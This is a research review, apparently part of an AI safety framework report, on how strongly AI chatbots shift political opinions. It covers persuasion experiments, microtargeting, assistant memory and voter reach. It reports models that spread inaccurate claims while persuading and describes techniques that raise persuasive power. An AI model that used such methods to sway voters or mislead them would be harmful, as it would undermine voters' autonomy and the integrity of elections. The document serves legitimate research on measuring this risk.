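
An assistant that moves 1 voter in 1,000 from candidate A to candidate B does not change the result if A would otherwise have won by two million votes. But if A would have won by 180,000, B holds office only because of the assistant's influence, and on this view that is a grave harm even though no voter is measurably worse off.

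The developer has to decide whether to release the assistant before the election, when it can know only the risk. This is a reply to the objection that it may seem odd to judge the same assistant so differently depending on how other people vote. Drunk driving is reckless even when the driver gets home safely, and a company takes a similar chance with the election if it knows that its assistant leans and that nearly every voter uses it. On this view, the company should fix the lean before release, or hold the assistant back if it can't.

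European law is more lenient. The ban in Article 5 probably doesn't apply, and the Code of Practice is poorly suited to an accidental lean. If the assistant falls under the DSA, the company must assess the lean's effect on the election and take reasonable steps to reduce it, but it may keep the service running in the meantime.

To turn this view into a threshold, a developer would also have to decide how bad a wrongly decided election is compared with the thousands of deaths in OpenAI's severity floor. Neither the Code nor the DSA provides a scale for that comparison.

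## How much AI persuasion changes one person's views

The example of the 100 million voters assumes that the assistant switches 1 vote in 1,000, and all four views on diffuse harm depend on how realistic that figure is. In controlled experiments on more than 80,000 people, AI persuasion shifted opinions by anywhere from about 2 points to more than 20 on a 100-point scale. The largest shifts occurred when models were instructed to persuade, people knew little about the subject, and researchers asked for their opinions right after the conversation.

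### Persuasion before chatbots

Ordinary campaigning changes very few votes. In *The Minimal Persuasive Effects of Campaign Contact in General Elections*, Kalla and Broockman (2018) analysed 49 field experiments that compared voters whom campaigns had contacted with similar voters they had not. Their best estimate of the average effect on Americans' choice of candidate in general elections was zero.

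In *The small effects of political advertising are small*, Coppock, Hill and Vavreck (2020) found across 59 randomized experiments that political advertisements changed a candidate's rating by about 0.05 of a point on a five-point scale, and vote intentions by less than one percentage point. These effects hardly depended on what the advertisements said, who ran them or who saw them.

Opinions on policy are easier to change than opinions of the main candidates, because most people have thought less about policy. Video advertisements on policy issues shift opinion by about 4.5 points, according to a Smithsonian article republished by Brewminate. It is fairer to compare the results of AI studies on policy with that figure than with zero.

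### Conversations with 76,977 people

*The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025) is the largest of the AI studies. Between December 2024 and May 2025, 76,977 adults in the UK took part in three experiments. They rated their agreement with a political statement from 0 to 100, discussed it with one of 19 AI models, and rated it again. The researchers told the model which side to argue. The conversations covered 707 political positions, balanced between left and right, and lasted nine minutes on average. The effect is the difference between these participants' average final rating and that of a control group who had no persuasive conversation.

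The most persuasive standard model, a version of GPT-4o from March 2025, moved people by 11.8 points. GPT-4.5 moved them by 10.5 and Grok-3 by 9.1. In the published version of the study, Hackenburg and colleagues report that a 200-word argument moved readers by 6.1 points when GPT-4o wrote it and 6.9 when GPT-4.5 did, and that a conversation with the same model moved people 3 to 4 points more. Argyle, Busby and colleagues (2025), in *Testing theories of political persuasion using AI*, found that interaction had no clear advantage over a generic message on controversial issues in the United States. Hackenburg and colleagues had a much larger sample, so they could detect smaller differences, but the advantage of conversation may not hold for every topic.

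The researchers also tested what makes a model more persuasive:

- **Size.** Ten times as much training computation added about 1.6 points. Among models that companies had already refined for public use, size made no reliable difference. Two versions of GPT-4o, thought to be equal in size, differed by 3.5 points because OpenAI had trained them differently after the initial stage.
- **Training for persuasion.** The researchers trained a second model to predict which of at least 12 possible replies would change the person's mind most, and used that reply. This added 2.3 points for open models, which anyone can download and modify, but only 0.6 for the companies' own models. Training models to copy successful conversations did not significantly help.
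- **Prompting.** The best of eight strategies was to tell the model to offer facts and evidence. It produced a shift of 10.6 points, against 8.3 for a plain instruction to be as persuasive as possible. Appealing to the person's moral values did worse than the plain instruction.

Personalisation also helped, but by less than a point.

Training for persuasion raised the effect of Llama 3.1 8B, a small open model, from about 6 points to 9, as much as the August 2024 version of GPT-4o. So training computation, which the EU's AI Act uses to presume that a model has high-impact capabilities, is a poor guide to persuasive power. A developer that tests only its largest models, or doesn't retest after an update, could miss a substantial increase.

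Most of the successful methods also led the model to make more factual claims, and each extra claim was associated with about 0.3 points of additional persuasion. Many of the claims were wrong. Hackenburg and colleagues used an AI model with web search to check 466,769 of them, after comparing its ratings with those of professional fact-checkers on a sample. It rated 81% of the claims accurate. But when the researchers told the March version of GPT-4o to rely on information, the accuracy of its claims fell from 78% to 62%.

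The false claims don't seem to have caused the persuasion. When the researchers told a large Llama model to make facts up, it made more false claims but was no more persuasive. A model pushed to produce many claims apparently runs short of true ones. The false claims still matter for a safety framework, because a voter who switches after hearing several of them has a stronger complaint than one who switches after an accurate argument.

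Hackenburg and colleagues estimated that a model combining the most effective methods would move the average person by 15.9 points and people who initially disagreed by 26.5 points. About 30% of its claims would be inaccurate.

### AI against debaters and canvassers

A later study, *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026), compared AI with skilled people using 18,978 text conversations with 6,923 participants. Three of its four experiments concerned ten British policy questions. Participants did not know whether they were talking to a person or a machine, and the control group chatted with ChatGPT about something non-political. The human experts included 56 elite debaters, four of them world champions. The debaters chose the issues, researched them for about eight hours and competed for prizes of up to £1,000.

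| Persuader | Average shift on a 0–100 scale |
|---|---|
| Ordinary online workers | 4.7 points |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 points |
| Top tenth of online workers in a persuasion tournament | 7.2 points |
| Elite debaters | 8.3 points |
| The same debaters after coaching | 9.7 points |
| AI limited to human speed and message length | About 10 points |
| AI without those limits | About 13 points |

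The coaching let debaters practise against the AI and see what it would have said in their place. The AI was still more persuasive than they were, mainly because it wrote more. It wrote 294 words per reply, almost instantly, while the debaters wrote 54 words in about a minute and a half. When the AI was restricted to their pace and length, it made about 12 checkable claims per conversation instead of 37, and it only matched the coached debaters.

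People were bad at noticing false claims. The share of a persuader's claims that were inaccurate had almost no correlation with whether the listener felt lied to. This gives us less reason to expect that users will protect themselves by discounting what an inaccurate model says.

The fourth experiment measured behaviour by letting participants give any part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children after talking to Claude Opus 4.6 or to canvassers from a firm that had raised money for the charity. Compared with a control conversation, the AI raised the average gift by 21 pence and the canvassers by 7 pence. Google DeepMind's study of 10,101 people had found much weaker effects on donations to political campaigns, so the effect may depend heavily on the cause. Hackenburg and colleagues also gave their model a strategy chosen for fundraising, explaining what each donation would achieve.

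In September 2026 the researchers contacted participants again. Among the 2,782 respondents from the policy experiments, the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9 (95% confidence interval 0.4 to 3.3) five to ten months after their conversation, so a small effect probably remained. The effect of human persuaders was no longer detectable, and neither was any effect on donations. In the 2025 study, between 36% and 42% of GPT-4o's effect remained after a month.

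A single conversation in the spring would therefore have little effect on an autumn election. A conversation in the final week could matter much more, as could an assistant that people consult all year. It is still unknown whether repeated conversations sustain or strengthen the effect.

### Voters in the United States, Canada and Poland

Results on policy questions are an imperfect guide to elections. In *Persuading voters using human–artificial intelligence dialogues*, Lin, Czarnek and colleagues (2025) tested persuasion about candidates before the 2024 American presidential election and the 2025 Canadian and Polish elections. Each participant talked to a chatbot instructed to support one of the two leading candidates. In the American experiment, the conversation lasted only three rounds.

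The researchers compared people who talked to one chatbot with people who talked to an opposing one, and the figures below are the gaps between the two groups. If one chatbot moves its audience 5 points to the left and the other moves its audience 5 points to the right, the gap is 10 points. The effect of one chatbot compared with no political conversation would be roughly half the gap.

| Election | Participants | Gap in preference, 0–100 scale | Gap in stated votes |
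|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 2,306 | 2.9 points | Harris 3.1, Trump 2.2 percentage points |
| Canada | 1,530 | 10.0 points | Carney 8.4, Poilievre 9.8 percentage points |
| Poland | 2,118 | 9.9 points | Trzaskowski 9.5, Nawrocki 6.3 percentage points |

The Canadian and Polish gaps are for the standard chatbots. Other participants in those countries talked to restricted versions. When the chatbots used no facts or evidence, the gap in preference was 4.2 points instead of 10.0 in Canada and 2.2 instead of 9.9 in Poland. This fits the British finding that information accounts for most of the persuasive effect.

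Americans moved much less, perhaps because nearly all of them already had firm views on Donald Trump. Even so, *AI Chatbots Are Reshaping Political Persuasion* (Bailey and Torres, 2025) reports that the chatbot supporting Kamala Harris moved likely Trump voters 3.9 points towards her. About a third of the initial shift remained when Lin and colleagues contacted people again more than a month later, according to PsyPost's *AI can change political opinions by flooding voters*. They estimated this by checking whether the people who had moved most at first were still away from their starting point. This method is less reliable than comparing the two groups again, though it can detect smaller effects.

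The same researchers also tested AI persuasion about a Massachusetts ballot measure to legalise psychedelic drugs, with about 500 people. Among those without a strong opinion, people who talked to a chatbot arguing for the measure ended up 22.7 points more favourable than people who talked to one arguing against it. Strong opponents who talked to the chatbot in favour ended up 14.8 points more favourable than those who had a neutral conversation. AI may therefore sway voters more in referendums and local contests, where they know little about the choice, than in presidential elections.

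### Points on a scale are not votes

How many votes a shift in attitudes changes depends on how many people were already close to switching, so a shift of 10 points on an attitude scale doesn't mean that 10% of people changed their vote. Suppose 1,000 voters place themselves between 0, certain to vote for candidate A, and 100, certain to vote for candidate B. If a chatbot moves every one of them 3 points towards B, only those who started just below 50 change sides. There might be 5 such people (0.5% of voters) if the electorate is polarised, or 60 (6%) if many voters are undecided.

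In the experiments by Lin and colleagues, the gaps in preference and in stated votes were often similar in size, but not consistently enough to convert one into the other. In Poland, a 9.9-point gap in preference went with a gap of 6.3 percentage points in stated votes for Karol Nawrocki. Stated votes are also an imperfect measure of actual votes, because people gave them minutes after the conversation and some will have changed their minds or stayed at home.

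Persuasion can also change an election result by making a candidate's existing supporters more likely to vote. The pro-Trump chatbot raised Trump supporters' self-reported likelihood of voting by 2.6 points out of 100, and the pro-Harris chatbot had a similar effect on Harris supporters. The gain came mostly from people who had not been certain to vote. An attitude scale would not detect this effect, because these people already supported the candidate.

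For a safety framework, the share of people who switch sides is more useful than the average shift in opinion. In the 2026 study, 48% of those who initially opposed a policy supported it after talking to the AI, compared with 24% to 34% for the groups of human persuaders. But these figures include people who would have switched without any persuasion.

The closest figure to the example of the 100 million voters comes from the American experiment, where the share of people who said they would vote for Harris rose by 2.1 percentage points after they talked to the chatbot that supported her. In the example, 1 vote in 1,000 switches, or 0.1 percentage points. The example therefore assumes that an assistant with a slight, unplanned lean is about 5% as effective as one making a deliberate case.

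### Paid participants

Most of these experiments measured how people respond when they attend to an argument. In the British studies, participants had to complete at least two exchanges to be paid, and the researchers excluded people who failed a test of their engagement with the task. Outside a study, few voters would spend 14 minutes debating rail policy with a stranger's chatbot, and those who did might be unusually interested or open to persuasion.

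Chen, Kalla and colleagues (2025), in *A Framework to Assess the Persuasion Risks Large Language Model Chatbots Pose*, distinguish receiving a message from accepting it. A survey experiment pays people to receive the message and measures whether they accept it. If a conversation moves people by 10 points but only 5 in 100 of those invited finish it, the average effect on the people invited is 0.5 points. Chen and colleagues ran two survey experiments and a simulation to account for both steps. According to Hedrih (2026), in *Are AI chatbots a threat to democracy?*, they estimated that persuading one voter costs $48 to $75 with a chatbot and $100 with traditional campaign methods, but found that traditional methods currently scale better.

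Payment could also inflate results if participants guessed what the researchers wanted and answered to please them. Hackenburg and colleagues reply that this could hardly produce an effect still visible months later. That is a good answer for the 1.9 points that lasted, but it doesn't rule out that some of the original 12.9 points came from answers meant to please.

This discount applies more to a campaign's chatbot than to a general assistant. A campaign has to find voters and hold their interest, whereas someone who asks an assistant which party would cut her taxes already wants to read the answer. But an ordinary answer is less persuasive than a 14-minute debate, because it is shorter and the assistant has not been instructed to win her over.

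### Influence without an instruction to persuade

Few experiments have tested models that were simply answering a question. The best match from 2026 is *How latent and prompting biases in AI-generated historical narratives influence opinions*, by Shu, Karell and colleagues. They asked 1,912 Americans to read summaries of two events, the Seattle general strike of 1919 and the 1968 student protests that led to the first ethnic studies departments. Participants then answered questions on related subjects, such as when strikes are appropriate. The researchers scored the answers from 1 (extremely conservative) to 5 (extremely liberal).

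People who read Wikipedia's summaries averaged 3.47, with higher scores meaning more liberal views. Those who read summaries by GPT-4o, told to write as a historian and teacher, averaged 3.57. When the model was told to slant its summaries, the average was 3.67 for the liberal version and 3.36 for the conservative one. All the summaries were factually accurate, so the differences came from framing and emphasis. Without instructions to slant the summaries, GPT-4o still shifted views about half as much as it did with the liberal slant.

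A tenth of a point on a five-point scale is equivalent to 2.5 points on a scale from 0 to 100. That is small compared with the effects of deliberate persuasion, but participants read only two short texts. Further checks showed that GPT-4o tended to frame similar events in the same liberal direction, so the effect is likely to be correlated across readers.

The result is fragile, however. When Shu and colleagues split readers into liberals, moderates and conservatives, the default summaries had no detectable effect on any group. They also tested only two events. Because they compared GPT-4o with Wikipedia, the gap shows that the two sources lean differently, but not which is closer to neutral. Yale University's *AI's hidden bias* (2026) reports that one of the researchers called the effects modest but thought they could compound with repeated use. The study could not test this because it measured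 readers in a single sitting and did not contact them again.

Only one well-known experiment has looked at votes. In *Hidden Persuaders* (2024), Potter, Lai and colleagues had 935 registered American voters discuss the presidential candidates with AI models that were not instructed to persuade. The Democratic candidate's lead among these voters grew from 0.7 to 4.6 percentage points. That shift is far larger than 1 vote in 1,000, but it comes from a before-and-after comparison, and many users would never start a conversation about the candidates.

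Other studies cover cases between an accidental lean and open advocacy. University of Washington researchers gave chatbots hidden instructions such as "Respond as a radical left U.S. Democrat" and let people use them to learn about obscure subjects, including a 1900 wildlife law. The biased models shifted people's opinions, according to PsyPost's *Just a few chats with a biased AI*. UW News' *With just a few messages, biased AI chatbots swayed people's political views* (2025) reports that they often did this by changing how they framed a topic.

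Framing also had an effect in a study of 336 people deciding on the US defence budget. Wise, Zhou and colleagues (2025) found in *A Crowdsourced Study of ChatBot Influence in Value-Driven Decision Making Scenarios* that chatbots which presented the issue in terms of particular values led people to choose different budgets than a neutral chatbot did.

A slanted AI summary can shift people's views without any conversation. In *AI summaries in online search influence users' attitudes*, Xu, Dash and colleagues (2025) showed people search results with an AI summary that stressed either the benefits or the harms of something. These readers' attitudes, intended behaviour and support for policies were closer to the summary's position than those of people who saw no summary. Attitudes moved further when the summary was at the top of the page than in the middle. Such summaries reach people who never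 chose to consult a chatbot, so reach is a bigger part of the problem than it would be for a campaign's debating bot.

A slant in a model's answers probably persuades people less once they suspect it. *Perceived political bias in large language models reduces persuasive abilities* (2026) reports that people are harder to persuade when they think the model is politically biased. Most people in its control group did not yet have strong opinions about whether the model was biased. Users may become warier as politicians accuse more chatbots of taking sides, although a slight slant in an ordinary answer is harder to suspect than an open argument.

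### How far "tiny per person" holds

The effects of campaign contact and political advertising can fairly be called tiny. The effect of an assistant's everyday lean may be tiny too, though the evidence is thin. If even one twenty-fifth of the 2.5-point effect in the history experiment carried over to votes, 1 voter in 1,000 would switch. Nobody has measured how much carries over, so the assumption in the example is plausible but unproven.

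When a model is used to persuade, its effect on each person is too large to call tiny. A shift of 13 points in 14 minutes is large by the standards of political persuasion, even if most of it fades, and elite debaters could not match it. The effect can be about two-thirds larger than average for people who at first disagreed with the model's position. A campaign that got even a modest share of undecided voters to talk to such a model in the last week before a referendum could measurably affect each of those voters.

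A developer that wants to cover both cases has to test a model's persuasive power separately from any lean in its everyday answers. To test persuasive power, the developer should use the best available prompts and training, then contact participants again months later to see how much of the effect has lasted. To test for a lean, it should also measure how the answers change the views of people who only asked for information.

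## Whether tailoring messages to the individual makes them stronger

Microtargeting means choosing or writing a message to fit what the persuader knows about the recipient. In many persuasion experiments, the only information the model had about participants was what they typed, but campaigns and AI companies often have much more. During the 2016 American election campaign, the consultancy Cambridge Analytica used the Facebook data of 50 million voters to aim political advertisements at particular people, and its chief executive claimed that it could sway them by exploiting their psychological weaknesses. An AI model can microtarget millions of people at very little cost.

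Experiments suggest that tailoring a message to the individual usually makes it little stronger than a good message sent to everyone. But the model in these experiments had far less information about each person than an assistant can collect over months of conversation.

### What to compare a tailored message with

People use "tailoring" for three different things, and each needs its own comparison.

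| What the persuader does | Example | Fair comparison |
|---|---|---|
| Chooses among finished messages | A campaign shows one advertisement to Democrats and another to Republicans | The one advertisement that works best on the whole population, shown to everyone |
| Writes a message to fit a profile | A model writes an appeal for a 60-year-old Catholic teacher | The best message the same model can write without the profile |
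| Adapts during a conversation | A voter tells a chatbot that she worries about rent, and it argues from there | An equally long conversation in which the chatbot ignores what she says |

If the chatbot also has stored data about the voter, researchers can find out what the data adds by running the same chatbot without it.

Comparing a tailored message with no message can show that the message works, but not that tailoring made it stronger. Suppose half the voters are Democrats and half are Republicans. Advertisement X moves Democrats by 6 points and Republicans by 2, while advertisement Y moves Democrats by 1 and Republicans by 5. X moves the average voter by 4 points if everyone sees it, and Y by 3. Showing X to Democrats and Y to Republicans moves the average voter by 5.5 points, 1.5 more than showing everyone X.

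The campaign could truthfully say that its targeted advertising was 5.5 points better than nothing, or 4 points better than showing each party the wrong advertisement. But it could have shown X to everyone, and targeting was only 1.5 points better than that. If X had been the better advertisement for both parties, targeting would have gained nothing.

### Choosing an advertisement for each group

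Tappin, Wittenberg and colleagues made the right comparison, between tailored and untailored messages, in a 2023 paper that MIT News' *Study* describes. They first showed more than 23,000 people video advertisements for either an immigration bill or a universal basic income, to learn which ones worked on whom. They then tested three strategies on more than 5,000 new people. Some saw the advertisement that had done best overall, some saw one picked at random, and some saw one that a machine-learning model had picked to suit them.

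Targeting people by a single characteristic, such as party affiliation, was up to 70% more effective than showing everyone the best advertisement. Microtargeting by as many as four characteristics added no further gain.

The 70% gain from targeting is large, but it applies to an effect that may be small. If the best advertisement moves people by 3 percentage points, targeting raises that to 5.1. Advertisements for candidates typically change vote intentions by less than one percentage point, so the same gain would add less than 0.7 points. The gain differed a good deal between the two policies, and it was smaller in a second experiment that simulated a less common type of campaign.

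Few campaigns could copy the method, because they would have to test their advertisements on thousands of people first. David Rand, one of the researchers, says in MIT News that this is easier in business, because a shop can see whether someone bought the product, whereas a campaign rarely finds out how anyone voted. Campaigns may not be using their best single advertisement either. Stafford argues in *Our intuitions about political advertising are poor* that campaigners struggle to set aside their own reaction to an advertisement, and so probably lose a lot of persuasive effect when choosing which ones to run.

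### Writing to fit a demographic profile

A language model can write a new message for each person, which removes the need for a stock of finished advertisements. *Evaluating the persuasive influence of political microtargeting with large language models* (Hackenburg and Margetts, 2024) tested such messages on 8,587 Americans. Participants gave ten details about themselves, including age, religion, occupation and party. GPT-4 then wrote a message of about 200 words on one of four issues for each participant, except for a control group that read no message. Some messages used between one and nine of the person's real details, some used false details, and some used none.

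| Issue | Real details | False details | No details |
|---|---|---|---|
| Digital privacy | 8.0 points | 8.0 points | 6.4 points |
| Sanctions on China | 7.3 points | 4.2 points | 11.9 points |
| Support for NATO | 5.6 points | 1.0 points | 8.4 points |
| Renewable energy | 0.4 points | 0.1 points | 1.1 points |
| Weighted average | 4.8 points | 3.1 points | 6.2 points |

On average, the tailored messages did no better than the generic ones (4.8 versus 6.2, a difference that could be due to chance). On China and NATO, the generic messages were significantly more persuasive. Tailoring a message to nine details about the reader worked no better than tailoring it to one.

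In the NATO result, messages written for the right person were nearly six times as persuasive as messages written for the wrong person, but the generic message was more persuasive than either. A researcher who had tested only the two kinds of tailored message would have concluded that microtargeting was highly effective.

Hackenburg and Margetts called the generic text the "best message", but GPT-4 wrote it on request and nobody had tested it against alternatives. Comparing tailored messages with a campaign's strongest generic message would have been a harder test of tailoring. Hackenburg and Margetts suggest that GPT-4 may have misjudged what particular groups believe, or may have written to a stereotype that put people off.

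Argyle and colleagues also found no clear gain from tailoring in two experiments, on immigration and on teachers' political views in the classroom, with about 1,800 Americans each. Every type of message, tailored or generic, moved opinions by roughly 2.5 to 4 points. The experiments were large enough to detect a difference of 2 points but could have missed a smaller one.

### Matching a message to a personality

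Researchers who tailor messages to personality report more success. In *The potential of generative AI for personalized persuasion at scale*, Matz, Teeny and colleagues (2024) had ChatGPT and an earlier model write advertisements and political appeals for people with particular traits or moral values. One example was an iPhone advertisement for someone "reserved and quiet". In seven experiments with 1,788 people in total, they ran 33 tests of whether a message worked better on the people it suited. The result went in the expected direction in 30 tests and was statistically significant in 20.

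Most of these tests compared a matching message with a mismatched one, or asked whether a message's intended audience liked it more than other people did. As Matz and colleagues acknowledge, such tests can't show whether matching helps or mismatching hurts. Only their last experiment included generic advertisements. People who saw a personalised advertisement for a weekend in Rome were willing to pay $117 more for the trip than people who saw a generic one. For Nike shoes, the difference was not significant. The generic advertisements were also a weak comparison, because the researchers had asked ChatGPT only for "a short ad" and used whatever it wrote.

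Simchon, Edwards and Lewandowsky (2024), in *The persuasive effects of political microtargeting*, focused on openness, a personality trait that includes a taste for new experiences. In four studies, British participants rated the persuasiveness of ten political advertisements from 1 to 5. They gave slightly higher ratings to advertisements whose style better matched their own openness. For each standard deviation of mismatch, ratings fell by 0.07 to 0.08 of a point for real Facebook advertisements and by 0.03 for versions that ChatGPT had rewritten.

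To show what this could mean in an election, Simchon and colleagues simulated 100,000 people and estimated that tailoring would persuade 2,490 more of them. That is about 25 times the rate of 1 in 1,000 in the example of the 100 million voters, but the simulation counted people as persuaded if their rating of the advertisement passed the midpoint of the scale, whether or not they changed their opinion or their vote. It also compared a perfect match with a typical mismatch, not with the best generic advertisement.

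People can rate an argument as persuasive without accepting it. Simchon and colleagues defend their use of such ratings by citing a meta-analysis in which ratings of persuasiveness had a correlation of 0.41 with attitudes or intentions, which accounts for only about 17% of the variation. The link to behaviour can be weaker still. *Sensed but Not Told* (2026), a study of chatbots that secretly adapt to people's bodily signals, cites experiments in which a chatbot's emotional language and apparent personality changed how much people trusted it but did not consistently change what they donated to charity.

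If personality matching works, telling people about it may not protect them. In one experiment by Matz and colleagues, the effect was much the same when participants knew that an AI had written the advertisements for different personalities. Carrella, Simchon and colleagues (2025) tested pop-up warnings in three studies and found that they did not eliminate the persuasive advantage of microtargeted messages (*Warning people that they are being microtargeted fails to eliminate persuasive advantage*).

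Teeny and Matz, who both worked on the personality studies, objected that ten simple demographic facts were too little for GPT-4 to work with. Hackenburg and Margetts (2024), in *Reply to Teeny and Matz*, answered that facts such as party and age strongly shape political opinions, and that campaigns have these facts, unlike personality scores. They also pointed out that they had measured changes in attitude in a large randomised experiment. Their argument is stronger for judging what an ordinary campaign could do today. But they agreed that richer data might produce a gain they had not found, and an AI assistant is well placed to collect such data.

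### What personal details add to a conversation

The best-known figure for personalised AI persuasion comes from *On the conversational persuasiveness of GPT-4* (Salvi, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues, 2025). In the study, 900 people each debated either another human or GPT-4 online for ten minutes, on questions such as whether students should wear school uniforms. In half the debates, the opponent knew the person's gender, age, ethnicity, education, employment and political affiliation.

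When GPT-4 had personal details about the people it debated, the odds that they moved towards its side were 81.2% higher than when they debated a human who lacked those details. This figure combines the effect of replacing a human with an AI and the effect of supplying the details. Without the details, the odds were 21.9% higher with GPT-4 than with a human, though that difference could be due to chance. Human debaters did not benefit significantly from having the details.

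Isolating the effect of personalisation means comparing GPT-4 with and without the personal details. Salvi and colleagues originally reported that this difference was statistically significant, but they had made a calculation error. Their *Author Correction* (Salvi, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues, 2026), published in September, reports that the details raised the odds by 48.7%, with a 95% confidence interval from −2.9% to +127.6%. The experiment is therefore compatible with both no gain and more than a doubling of the odds. *Successive Training Stages and Large Language Model Persuasion* (2026), published in October, still cites the larger figure of 81.2% as evidence of a consensus that personalisation is decisive.

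Hackenburg and colleagues had a far larger sample in their 2025 experiments on British political issues, and they compared the same models with and without personal data. They tried three methods:

- They added the person's starting opinion, and the reasons the person had written for it, to the model's instructions.
- They trained models on past conversations, about half of which came with this information and nine further details, such as age, party and trust in AI.
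- They used the same data to predict which of several possible replies would persuade that person most.

Together, these methods added 0.43 points to the average shift in opinion, with a confidence interval from 0.22 to 0.64. No method added more than a point in any of the experiments. The average shift was 9.4 points, so personal data made the models about 5% more persuasive.

The gain from using personal data may be so small because people reveal much of the same information in conversation. A voter who opposes a new railway because of its cost will probably say so in her first message, and any competent model can respond to that without knowing her age or party.

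How much a model gains from adapting to what people tell it is less clear. Hackenburg and colleagues found that a model told to draw out people's views before arguing was less persuasive than one told simply to be as persuasive as possible. Argyle and colleagues tried motivational interviewing, in which the model asks questions that help people find their own reasons to change, but it did not clearly beat a single generic message. Neither result shows that responding to a person's objections is useless, because a model that spends its turns asking questions has fewer left for the facts and evidence that persuaded people most.

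### Assistants that remember their users

Many people now use assistants that remember earlier conversations. *Tailored to you* (Akbulut, Breuch and colleagues, 2026), a Google DeepMind study, tested the effects of this memory over five days. Its 992 participants talked to a chatbot about their relationships for 15 to 20 minutes a day. One group's chatbot received summaries of its earlier conversations with the person, another group's had a profile based on a long questionnaire, and the control group's had no personal information.

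People in all three groups felt closer to the chatbot as the days passed and found it more competent and useful. Personalisation made no detectable difference to any of this. After the first session, people with personalised chatbots said they were less inclined to take the advice. Memory can't have caused this, because the memory group's chatbot had nothing to remember yet. The researchers suggest that its instructions on how to personalise may have caused it.

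Two results are less reassuring. In a test on the last day, the memory group accepted slightly more of the AI's plausible suggestions than the control group did, though no more of the impossible ones. The number of personal details people revealed also grew faster in the memory group. Both findings are tentative because they come from exploratory analyses that weren't corrected for the number of tests. If the second finding holds up, people could end up telling more to an assistant that remembers more, which would give it still more to remember.

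None of this measures political persuasion, and the chatbot had no instruction to persuade anyone. By the last day, it could draw on little more than an hour of earlier conversation. Someone who has used an assistant every day for a year may have told it about her debts, her health, her quarrels and which arguments have changed her mind before. The profiles in the persuasion experiments contained much less information, so those experiments are weak evidence about what such an assistant could do.

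### Setting levels with and without personal data

If personal data makes a model only 5% more persuasive, a campaign that reaches 105,000 people without that data has about the same effect as one that reaches 100,000 with it. In that case, a developer should worry more about how many people a model will reach, and how much argument it can give each of them, than about what personal data it has. A rule that banned only personalised persuasion would leave about 95% of the effect.

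Tailoring matters more once a persuader reaches everyone. Suppose someone used the assistant from the 100-million-voter example to win votes for candidate B. With a 5% gain from tailoring, the number of switched votes would rise from 100,000 to 105,000. With a 70% gain, the largest that Tappin and colleagues found, it would rise to 170,000, and the margin would shift by 340,000 votes instead of the 200,000 without tailoring.

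If an assistant has an accidental political lean, personalisation could strengthen or weaken its effect. An assistant that fits its answers to what each user already believes might push left-wing users further left and right-wing users further right, so that much of the effect on the result cancels out. A developer that asks political questions only from a new account would not see this, so it should repeat them with a range of realistic user histories. Outsiders would find such checks difficult because, as Matz and colleagues warn, it is nearly impossible to reconstruct what each person saw when every message is different.

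Memory of past conversations is the main reason to distrust thresholds based on short tests. In the manipulation experiments by Akbulut and colleagues, each participant had only one conversation with the model. Suppose a developer sets its limit at an average shift of 10 points in such a test, and a year of memory makes the model 50% more persuasive. A model that only just passed could then shift its regular users by an average of 15 points. The developer might never find out, because it can add memory to an assistant after release without changing the model it tested.

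A developer could measure the difference memory makes by recruiting volunteers from its regular users, switching memory on for a random half, and comparing how far the model shifts each group's views over several months. Until then, it should set the limit for short tests below the shift it is willing to accept, and test again whenever it gives the assistant access to more of a user's past.

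## Whether small effects add up outside experiments

AI persuasion has a smaller effect in an election than in an experiment. Many voters never ask an assistant about politics, and others skim the answer, forget it before polling day or hear the opposite from someone else. Even if an assistant changes many votes, the changes may cancel out. The example of the 100 million voters leaves out these factors by assuming that everyone uses the assistant, nobody switches back before polling day and every switch favours candidate B.

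### How many voters ask

About a quarter of Americans use chatbots every day, according to Pew Research Center (2026), but far fewer consult them about elections. In an October survey of 5,273 adults, 8% were using chatbots for information about the 2026 midterms (Van Green, 2026, *Few Americans Say They Are Asking AI Chatbots for 2026 Election Information*). In May, 15% of 1,892 registered voters said they planned to seek political information from chatbots, according to *Who's Asking AI About the 2026 Election?* (2026).

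If 8% of the 100 million voters ask the assistant about the election, it reaches 8 million people. If it changes the votes of 1 in 1,000 of them, it switches 8,000 votes instead of 100,000. To switch 100,000, it would have to win over 1 in 80 of the people who ask. That is about 60% of the effect that a chatbot openly arguing for Kamala Harris had on stated votes in the American experiment, which is a lot to expect from an accidental lean.

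The 8% may understate the audience, though, because someone who asks why rents are rising may not think of the answer as election information. *Who's Asking AI About the 2026 Election?* also predicts that many more voters will see AI answers at the top of their search results than in a chatbot. *What We Now Know About AI and Elections* (Bode and Groome, 2026) reports that 5% to 18% of the chatbot queries in two collections were political. Most asked for plain facts, such as the date of an election, and far fewer asked for a judgement, such as whom to vote for. Chatbots did sometimes recommend candidates before the midterms, according to *AI chatbots are becoming political advisers* (McQue, 2026).

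This early evidence from 2026 concerns how people used chatbots and what the chatbots told them. It doesn't show whether anyone voted differently as a result.

### What a persuaded voter costs

A campaign that wants voters to talk to its chatbot has to recruit them. Chen and colleagues bought advertisements on Meta's platforms that invited people to chat. They spent $199.74 and got 55 conversations, at $3.68 each including computing costs. Offering people $1 to take part lowered the cost to $2.64, and recruiting through Prolific, a website for paid survey participants, would cost about $2.39.

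They converted these into a cost per persuaded voter using their experiment on whether undocumented immigrants should pay the lower college fees charged to state residents. Support rose by about 13 percentage points right after a conversation, and about 5 points of that remained five weeks later. If 5 in every 100 conversations produce a lasting change of mind, each persuaded voter costs between $48 ($2.39 ÷ 0.05) and $74 ($3.68 ÷ 0.05).

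Chen and colleagues calculated their $100 figure for traditional campaigning differently. A video advertisement that viewers can't skip costs about $50 per thousand viewings in an election year, and in the experiment a campaigner's video worked about as well as the chatbot. But people who are paid to watch a video watch more closely than people waiting for a different one to start, so Chen and colleagues asked 12 experts how much of the effect would remain in real life. The median answer was 14%, but they used the lowest, 1%, which reduced the effect from 5 points to 0.05.

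With the median answer, the cost of persuading a voter by advertisement would fall from $100 to about $7. The chatbot estimates include no discount. If the chatbot also kept only 14% of its effect, its cost per persuaded voter would rise from $48 to about $340. Chen and colleagues acknowledge both assumptions, and a smaller discount for chatbots may be fair because people who answer an invitation to chat have chosen to take part. Still, the estimates don't establish that chatbots are the cheaper way to persuade. They also count anyone who changes their mind about a policy as a persuaded voter, though that person's vote may not change.

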